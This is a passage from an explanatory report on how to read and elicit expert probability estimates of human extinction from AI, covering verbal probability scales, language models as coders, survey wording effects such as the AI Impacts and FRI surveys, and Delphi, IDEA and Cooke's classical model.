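Many extinction estimates are at or below the lowest probabilities in most of the tables. The lowest band on Kent's chart runs from 2% to 12%, the lowest on the US intelligence scale is 1% to 5%, and Wark's respondents could answer 0 or 10 but nothing between. The IPCC has one term for everything below 1%. In Mosteller and Youtz's compilation, the average for "impossible" is 1%, which is the top of Garfinkel's range for an existential catastrophe from AI.

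Adding adverbs does little to help authors express very small probabilities. Mosteller and Youtz found that a modifier such as "very" roughly halves the distance to 0% or 100%. If "unlikely" means 20%, the most common answer in Wark's survey, an author would have to write "very" eight times to get below 0.1%.

The probability people read into a word also depends on the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, says that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. For equally common events, they read it as a higher probability when the consequences are severe. Extinction is unprecedented and as severe as an event can be, so the first effect would lower the probability people read into a word and the second would raise it. None of the tables shows which effect is stronger for such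 an event.

Professionals who warn of rare dangers sometimes use strong words for low probabilities. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may use the word this way because they regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high.

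How common each estimate is among experts can matter more than the word they use. Suppose nine experts in ten put the probability of extinction at 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. If those at 1% call extinction "possible" 20% of the time and those at 30% do so 60% of the time, then 18% of all experts believe 1% and say "possible", and 6% believe 30% and say it. Three-quarters of the experts who call extinction "possible" therefore put it at 1%, although those at 30% are three times as likely to use the word.

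The estimate also depends on whether the speaker talks about extinction or survival. In Mosteller and Youtz's human averages, as Petridis and colleagues report them, the values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, not 100. So a coder who reads "humanity is likely to survive" and subtracts from 100 gets a risk 15 points higher than one who reads "extinction is unlikely". The European food-safety agency's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research finding that some readers take "unlikely" to mean that the event will not happen at all. Kent wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" sounds much more dismissive than the writer intends.

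Many phrases do not express a likelihood. Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" shows how sincerely he holds the view, not how probable the event is. Kent lists "could" as a synonym for "possible" and notes that analysts also use it to describe a capability. Hubinger's post has the same ambiguity. A coder who used the most common answer in Wark's survey would assign 50% to Marks's statement that extinction or something similar "could happen in the next few years". The time horizon is also unclear, since only 34% of Wark's respondents chose the most common reading of "next few years", two to five years.

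Other phrases describe the state of the evidence. Beard and colleagues quote the geophysicist Jeffrey Love, who wrote of extreme solar storms that one can conclude only that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people call theories and hypotheses "likely" or "doubtful" but seldom give them numbers. "Cannot be ruled out" likewise means that the evidence does not exclude the event, so a coder can record only that the probability is above zero.

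### Language models as readers

An analyst with thousands of statements may want a language model to code them. Models come close to human averages when putting numbers on words without context. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, ten times each, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the words as people do. The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37, and most models also put "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but increased the differences between models. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once gave "impossible" 90% after reasoning about it.

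In a second test, each model chose a word for a given number and then, in a fresh query, assigned a number to that word. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Petridis and colleagues accepted only whole numbers, so their results don't show how models handle risks below 1%.

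Full sentences are harder to convert into numbers than single words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared models' scores for hedged answers to factual questions with people's ratings of the same answers. GPT-5 typically missed by about 13.5 points (a mean squared error of 183), and a different prompt raised the miss to almost 17. A much smaller model that they trained on human ratings missed by about 7. However, they discarded ratings far from the average and kept only 1,622 of 10,000 sentences, which removed much of the disagreement between people.

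The most serious problem for extinction claims is that a model may mix its own opinion with the speaker's. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They showed ten models, and 94 people in a baseline study, sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked for the probability from the speaker's point of view. Seven of the models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did. The researchers then used general-knowledge statements that were plainly true or false. On average, six of the better models gave the same word a probability 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People's answers shifted much less.

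A model that rates human extinction by AI as very unlikely might therefore understate the belief of an expert who calls it possible. The models tested were from 2024. Petridis and colleagues presented the probability words without statements, so their study doesn't show whether newer models have the same problem. A coder can check for it by running each sentence through the model twice, once as written and once with a neutral event in place of extinction. A large gap between the two estimates suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because human readers also adjust for how rare and severe an event is.

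Probability words may also mean something different when a language model uses them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities people attach to 115 phrases, then estimated the probabilities for GPT-4o's phrases from how often its answers to science questions were right. "Very likely" corresponded to 36% for GPT-4o and 85% for people. The estimate for GPT-4o's "likely" was exactly zero, which suggests that some of the estimates rest on few cases. Even so, an analyst should not have a model paraphrase an expert and then assign a probability based on the paraphrase.

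### "A real possibility of extinction this century"

Suppose an expert writes that there is "a real possibility of extinction this century". The event is human extinction and the horizon is the end of 2100. Neither Kent nor Wark lists "real possibility", so the coder has to use the nearest entries:

| Table | Nearest entry | Range | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | "Possible", with no adjective | Above 0%, below 100% | None |
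| Kent | "Serious possibility", as his board understood it | 20% to 80% | Not given |
| Wark | "Possibly" | 10% to 80% | 50% |
| Wark | "Serious possibility" | 25% to 95% | 60% (analysts), 70% (policy officers) |

Apart from Kent's unmodified "possible", the entries span 10% to 95%. The upper end is reasonable, because someone who thought extinction almost certain would probably have used a stronger phrase. The lower end is unreliable for extinction, because even a 1% chance of it is worth mentioning. Wark's respondents were analysts and officials who dealt with matters such as troop movements and foreign governments, where a chance that small seldom is. An expert who calls the danger "real" may also mean only that it is not science fiction.

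The coder should therefore record "above 0%, up to 95%", with no single figure, and note that the upper end comes from Wark. If the analysis needs a positive lower bound, the coder can run it once with 10% and once with 0.1%, and label both as assumptions. Entering 60%, the most common answer among Wark's analysts for "serious possibility", would assign this expert a probability six times Hubinger's stated minimum, although the expert may believe the probability is 1%.

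## Wording the question and the answer scale

When researchers ask experts directly for a probability, they don't have to guess what an expert means by "possible". Every answer concerns the same event, and the sample can include people who think the risk is negligible and would never have raised it themselves. But the result depends on the wording of the question, the answer scale and who agrees to take part. In one experiment with members of the public, changing the answer format and adding some examples lowered the typical estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000.

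The survey that worried Aird was an early attempt, a questionnaire that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute circulated at a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. For each of eight dangers, participants gave the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median answer (the middle one when ranked) for extinction from any cause was 19%. For superintelligent AI, the median was 5% for both at least a billion deaths and extinction, so the typical participant seems to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would leave no survivors. For wars, the median was 30% for at least a billion deaths and 4% for extinction.

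Sandberg and Bostrom's survey used a fixed date and three thresholds, which many later surveys have lacked. Its sample was much weaker, since all thirteen participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although they noted that some blanks might have meant zero.

### Event, date and conditions

How far two groups disagree can depend on the event they are judging. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 persuasion tournament. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that the tournament's experts gave extinction by 2100 six times the probability that superforecasters did. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the experts' probability was only about twice as high.

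A later FRI project brought together 22 people with strong views on AI. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When FRI asked about the next 1,000 years and widened the event to include AI halving the population and greatly reducing human wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Karger concluded that the two groups disagree mostly about when AI becomes dangerous. That is plausible, but FRI had changed the event as well as the date, and some sceptics may find a partial collapse much easier to imagine than extinction.

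A condition in the question can also raise or lower the answer. At a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, the organisers asked the audience for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that companies will proceed that way, and puts the risk at 30% if they do and 5% if they don't. Their overall probability is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, but they should answer the Harvard question with 30%. Comparing that answer with someone else's unconditional estimate may suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

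### Percentages or "1 in X"

Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten events with their odds, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal quotes these results from FRI's report in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* and attributes the gap to *anchoring*, the pull of a number that someone has just seen or thought of. In a well-known experiment, people guessed that more African countries belonged to the United Nations after they saw a roulette wheel land on a high number.

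Either the examples or the "1 in X" format could have produced the gap. The examples showed people very small numbers, and the median answer was lower even than one of them, the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The format may matter without any examples, because "1 in X" makes people think of lotteries. Percentages have the opposite effect, since hardly anyone uses them for events below 1%, and a person who believes in a one-in-a-million risk has to type 0.0001. FRI changed the examples and the format at the same time, so its data cannot separate their effects. Separating them would take four randomly assigned groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X", with one group in each pair seeing the examples. A fifth group could see examples of common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether the size of the probabilities in the examples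 matters.

The experiment doesn't show that the lower answer is more accurate. Rees's figure of one asteroid capable of global catastrophe every ten million years implies a chance of about 1 in 130,000 of such an impact between 2022 and 2100. A risk of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is therefore too low unless fewer than about one in a hundred such impacts would kill everyone and war, engineered pandemics and AI add almost no risk.

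The higher answer has its own problem, which titotal calls humility bias. Someone who knows little about supervolcanoes may think it arrogant to be 99% confident in anything, and so put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high. Researchers can detect this bias by including a few rare events with known frequencies in the same survey. If a respondent gives 5% to those as well, their 5% for extinction is weak evidence of the actual risk.

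FRI did not give the follow-up to experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how far their answers would move. There is reason to expect a smaller shift, since most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a much smaller shift could still matter. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, and a thousandfold drop would turn that into 1 in 33,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Some experts already think in very small numbers. In another survey that titotal shows, AI experts' answers for extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100 billion.

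### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Much of what people quote about AI researchers' views on extinction comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in 2025 but based on a survey from October 2023. The survey went to researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, reports that 18,459 addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

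Each respondent received one of three wordings of the extinction question, chosen at random. Everyone also received a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed such machines would exist one day and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

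| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The first event, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

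The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first wording ran from 0% to 70%. Journalists sometimes confuse the two statistics. IFLScience reported that the mean was 5%, when it was more than three times that. The median of 5% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey is the middle respondent's answer, though it can be misread as the share of researchers who expect disaster. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that nearly half of the respondents to that survey gave 10% or more.

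In the second row of the table, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though losing control is only one of those routes and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Most of the difference comes from round numbers. People answering in percentages tend to write 5 or 10 and rarely 7. When 47% of respondents give 10% or more, the median is 5%, and when 51% do, it is 10%. A shift of four respondents in a hundred is therefore enough to double the median. If the wording made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

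When people answer in round numbers, the median can also stay the same despite a real change in their answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% both times. Anyone with the individual answers can check for this by counting how many people chose each number and comparing the share above a threshold instead of the medians.

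The last row is also odd. "Extremely bad" is a wider category than extinction and disempowerment, and the question was conditional on the arrival of very capable machines. Both differences should raise the answer, but the mean is 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first wording. The most likely explanation is the layout. People who divide 100% among several boxes tend to start from an even split, which is 20% each for five boxes, whereas people answering a single question may start from 50%, since the event either happens or doesn't.

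AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the results by noting that they are similar across wordings. All three extinction questions had a median of 5% or 10%, and a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the figures, but it doesn't address the effect of the answer scale, because all four questions asked for percentages and none gave examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues cite the FRI experiment and accept that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, though they expect expertise and quantitative training to reduce it.

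### One question or several parts

Researchers can ask for the probability of extinction, or for the probabilities of its separate causes or steps. This choice can bias the answer in either direction. A list of causes reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, and the probabilities they give for the separate causes often add up to more than the probability they give for the whole, an effect known as unpacking. Long lists of steps that must all happen tend to bias the answer downward, which Carlsmith tested for with a three-premise version of his argument.

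titotal's example of the second problem is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won. Silver's likely mistake was to treat the stages as nearly independent, when a candidate who survives the first few has shown the strengths needed for the rest. An AI forecast built like Carlsmith's, with each premise conditional on the earlier ones, avoids the error only if the forecaster really does raise the later probabilities to reflect what the earlier premises imply.

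The AI Impacts survey inadvertently tested the effect of asking about parts before the whole. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, but only after giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The two events are nearly the same, yet the combined forecast, based on curves fitted to each person's answers, gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Thinking about the hardest job first may well have led respondents to give later dates for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, since only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

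Answers also depend on whether respondents supply a date or a probability. Those who named the year by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of being feasible gave answers that implied this point was 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

To test for unpacking, researchers can ask half the sample about the whole event and the other half about a complete list of causes that do not overlap. If people are consistent, the mean for the whole will be close to the sum of the means for the parts. The test requires means because medians need not add up. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the median extinction probabilities for individual dangers sum to about 17%, counting nuclear war only once, against 19% for the whole. That looks consistent, but participants answered all the questions on one form and could adjust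 their answers to fit.

### Who answers, and how worried they are

People who worry about AI may be more likely to complete a survey about it, and this possible self-selection is a serious concern when 85% of the invited researchers did not respond. On the first wording, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Among all the invited researchers, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if every nonrespondent put the risk below 10%, to 92%, if every nonrespondent put it at 10% or more.

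Grace and colleagues have a better answer to concerns about selection bias than most survey teams. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so the extinction question could have attracted few people, though the emails linked to earlier surveys where a curious recipient could have found out more. They also offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work to attract people with no interest in the subject. They then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither difference matters much, because researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction, and the share of people who took extremely bad outcomes seriously varied little with seniority.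 Researchers in Asia were also slightly less likely to respond. Those who had graduated there gave a median of 10%, so their underrepresentation would, if anything, lower the overall figure.

Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction, and those who had thought little or very little gave 5%. So even if every respondent with a strong interest took part because of it, removing them would leave the median at 5%. The data cannot rule out that people with little interest who did not respond hold different views from those who did.

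The gap between 9% and 5% may arise because thinking about AI risk leads people to see it as higher, or because people who already fear AI spend more time thinking about it. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell which. A worried respondent may also choose a high number to show that the subject deserves attention, and titotal suggests that safety researchers have a motive to believe their own work is important. He lists biases that could lower estimates too, such as assuming that the future will resemble the past and wanting to avoid distressing information.

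Researchers can study the effect of concern by questioning the same people before and after they hear the arguments, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did at the Harvard talk. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the paper and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard little about the subject raised their answers by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, eight gave the same answer as before and two lowered theirs.

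The starting figure was already ten times the AI researchers' median, partly because of the audience and partly because of the answer format. People chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and the middle one was 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip", which is a natural choice for someone with no opinion. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at 4% and someone who put it at 1 in 15 million would have ticked the same box. The rise after the talk is harder to explain by the format, but there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. A study could separate the effect of the arguments from that of the occasion by randomly assigning half of a sample to read the arguments before answering and the other half to read something neutral.

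### Surveys published in 2026

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on a larger survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, that did not ask for probabilities. Of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said that the two are roughly equal and 9% said that the risks are greater (Tech Brew, 2025). The University College London team also asked "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the open-ended answers by hand. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team members conclude that most are not.

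That conclusion doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. An open question about the greatest worry records only what comes to mind first, and someone can name misinformation while also putting the risk of extinction at 10%. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question does have the advantage of not suggesting an answer. A researcher who never mentions extinction unprompted, but writes 5% when asked for a number, may have made up the figure on the spot.

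AI researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development since 2023, but the survey questions differ too much to measure the change. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and the question offered no option to stop. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

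The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners and policymakers from 30 April 2026 for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Of these, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to continue pushing for American leadership in AI. The answer is directly relevant to policy, but it doesn't show what probability a respondent expects. Someone who would accept a 1% risk and expects 2% gives the same answer as someone who would accept 30% and expects 40%.

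Rankings of risks also depend on the question format. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to rate the severity of risks and to pick the three kinds that worried them most. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top worries but twentieth by severity. This is partly because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could pick their worries from the whole list.

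In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 language models to the first AI Impacts wording. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the question and its published answers were probably in the models' training data. Their 10%, like Ord's, is therefore not independent of the expert surveys.

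## Structured elicitation protocols

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey spent about 16 minutes on it, saw nobody else's reasoning and could not revise their answers. Structured elicitation protocols are fixed procedures that give experts more help and the analyst more to check. In the Delphi method, experts answer again after reading one another's reasons. IDEA adds open discussion. Cooke's classical model tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. Beard and colleagues rated methods like Delphi and IDEA above plain surveys for rigour, and weighted averages like Cooke's slightly below them. In 2020 they knew of no Delphi study that had quantified existential risk.

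### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every member of a panel the same questions and asks them to give reasons for their answers. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it, and invites the whole panel to answer again. This step is often repeated. Because panelists don't know who gave which answer, junior researchers can contradict famous ones, who can change their minds without embarrassment.

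*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method for 24 kinds of AI risk, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with each point standing for a 1% probability of that level over the next five years. In the second and third rounds, they saw their own earlier answers already filled in, along with histograms of the panel's answers and one another's anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

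The highest average probabilities of catastrophe were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions. The risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, an AI that helps someone build a bioweapon falls under both of the top two risks. If the 18 risks at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The researchers warn that they never asked for the combined probability.

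The experts largely agreed about who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who is most responsible for dealing with them, but after three rounds they still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It keeps Delphi's private answers but drops the aim of consensus and lets experts argue with one another directly. Ecologists have promoted it for projects with little money. As Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) explains, conservation researchers can rarely pay for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out steps that a facilitator can follow:

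1. Recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Have each expert study the problem alone and send in a private first estimate.
3. Combine the estimates and give each expert feedback.
4. Lead a discussion of the differences.
5. Collect a second private estimate from everyone and combine those.

The protocol also breaks each question about a quantity into four parts to reduce overconfidence. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the probability that the range contains the true value. The facilitator then adjusts all the ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert expects ransomware to hit between 20 and 100 hospitals next year, with a best estimate of 40, and is 60% sure of the range. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, which gives 10 to 130.

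Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef to eight groups, questioned them remotely and waited for the outcomes. They report that the protocol improved the participants' judgements.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI. Experts receive a model of how the harm would occur and estimate each of its parameters for AI systems at several levels of capability, with written reasons, rather than estimating the probability of a disaster directly. The facilitator steers the discussion towards the parameters on which the experts differ most, but they may keep their first answers. Like Carlsmith's six premises, estimating the parameters separately shows which step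 a disagreement is about.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the Classical Model in the late 1980s to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Alongside the questions of interest, the facilitator asks test questions whose answers the experts don't know but the facilitator knows or will soon learn. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) write that the best test questions ask for forecasts in the same field, such as forecasts of vaccination figures that an official report will publish the next month. Many studies use ten test questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

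For each question, an expert gives a 5% quantile (a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below), a 50% quantile (the median) and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With ten questions, the bins should contain 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers on average.

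The *calibration score* measures how well the expert's results fit this pattern. If M is the number of test questions, sᵢ the share of true answers that fell into bin i, and pᵢ the expected share, the analyst calculates

D = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. The analyst looks it up in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For an expert whose ten true answers fall 2, 3, 3, 2 across the bins,

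D = 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] = 20 × (0.555 − 0.243) = 6.22

| True answers in the four bins | True answers outside the 90% range | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 of 10 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The top row is the best possible result with ten questions, because each bin must contain a whole number of answers. The expert in the bottom row gave ranges that were far too narrow and scores about 19,000 times lower than the expert in the middle row.

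Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into smaller differences, and treat any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. A score of 0.10 suggests fairly ordinary bad luck, but a well-calibrated expert has only a 1.3% chance of missing four or more answers out of ten. In one of their examples, two experts give the same ranges, but the one who also gets four medians exactly right scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because an answer equal to the median counts towards the bin below it. Even so, most professionals do badly. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

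An expert could pass the calibration test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an *information score* that rewards concentrated answers. For each question, the analyst finds the span that covers every expert's quantiles (and the true answer, for a test question) and extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over the span:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

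Here rᵢ is the share of the span that bin i covers. On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The span depends on the whole panel's answers, so one expert's extreme answer usually raises everyone else's information score.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by a factor of a few, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. If the experts in the lower two rows of the table were equally informative, the expert with 2, 3, 3, 2 would get 99.995% of the weight.

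Experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, scores the resulting weighted combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and uses the combination that scores highest.

### How much performance weights gain

Researchers have disputed since 2008 whether performance weights beat equal weights. Cooke is a party to the dispute and co-wrote its most thorough recent review. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two approaches on 33 studies that clients commissioned between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of them. In 12 studies, the most commonly used weighting gave the same result as the best expert alone.

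The comparison favours performance weights because researchers test them on the same questions they used to set them. Ideally, they would test them on the questions of interest, but the answers to those rarely become known. Instead, they can hold back some of the test questions when setting the weights. Robert Clemen did this first, removing one question at a time, and performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage with 28 studies but no significant advantage with 40.

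Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his model, and gave a coin example. One expert says the coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so both experts get the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction, so performance weights do worse than equal weights every time. The example is sound, but it shows only that the early tests were too harsh. Measuring the true advantage of performance weights requires better tests.

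Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and judged them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two approaches were equally good. However, their typical advantage in the combined score fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times in this test. An earlier analysis of 62 studies by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues found a larger gain of 2.25 times, compared with 1.3 times for the newer studies on the same measure. The results also vary between studies. In the San Diego study, performance weights did worse on average no matter how many questions the researchers used to set them.

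The remaining advantage of performance weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, they had about twice the information score of equal weights but 75% of the calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss of calibration small, since experts on one panel commonly have calibration scores that differ by factors of thousands. But a combined score that multiplies information by calibration will favour an answer that is more precise and slightly less reliable. Someone estimating the chance of extinction, where the usual complaint is overconfidence, might reasonably prefer equal weights.

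### Test questions for an event with no past cases

There are no past human extinctions to test experts on, so an analyst would have to use questions about something else. This is common for smaller-scale problems. Researchers who needed estimates for a parasite that had just reached a new species of oyster tested the experts on other pairings of parasites and oysters. The equivalent for AI might be questions about next year's benchmark results. Beard and colleagues accept that skill at forecasting these might indicate some skill at forecasting the long-term future of AI, but they see no obvious way to find out how much. Even superforecasters became much less accurate on questions more than a year ahead.

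Skill may not carry over between kinds of question either. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other, so they want test questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so the matching test would ask for probabilities of events. Cooke proposed a version of the model for such questions, but few people have used it, and it needs many more test questions.

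People's accuracy is also less stable when they give probabilities than when they give quantiles. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people similar forecasting questions in both formats. Accuracy in three surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in two others when people gave quantiles, but only 17% when they gave probabilities. But the quantile format confused some participants, who entered decreasing values where they should have entered increasing ones.

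Very small probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each of them 0.1%. The chance that none of the events will happen is 37% if the first expert is right and 90% if the second is. So even 100 questions, ten times the usual number, could leave it unclear which expert to trust on a risk of 1%.

Instead of using test questions, an analyst could weight experts by their colleagues' opinion of them, but Beard and colleagues think such weights mean little. Another option is to give more weight to experts whose answers are consistent. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts on ice sheets the same question two years apart and forbade them to look at their first answers. An expert whose answer changed may have been guessing or may have learned something.

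### Manheim's infectious disease experts

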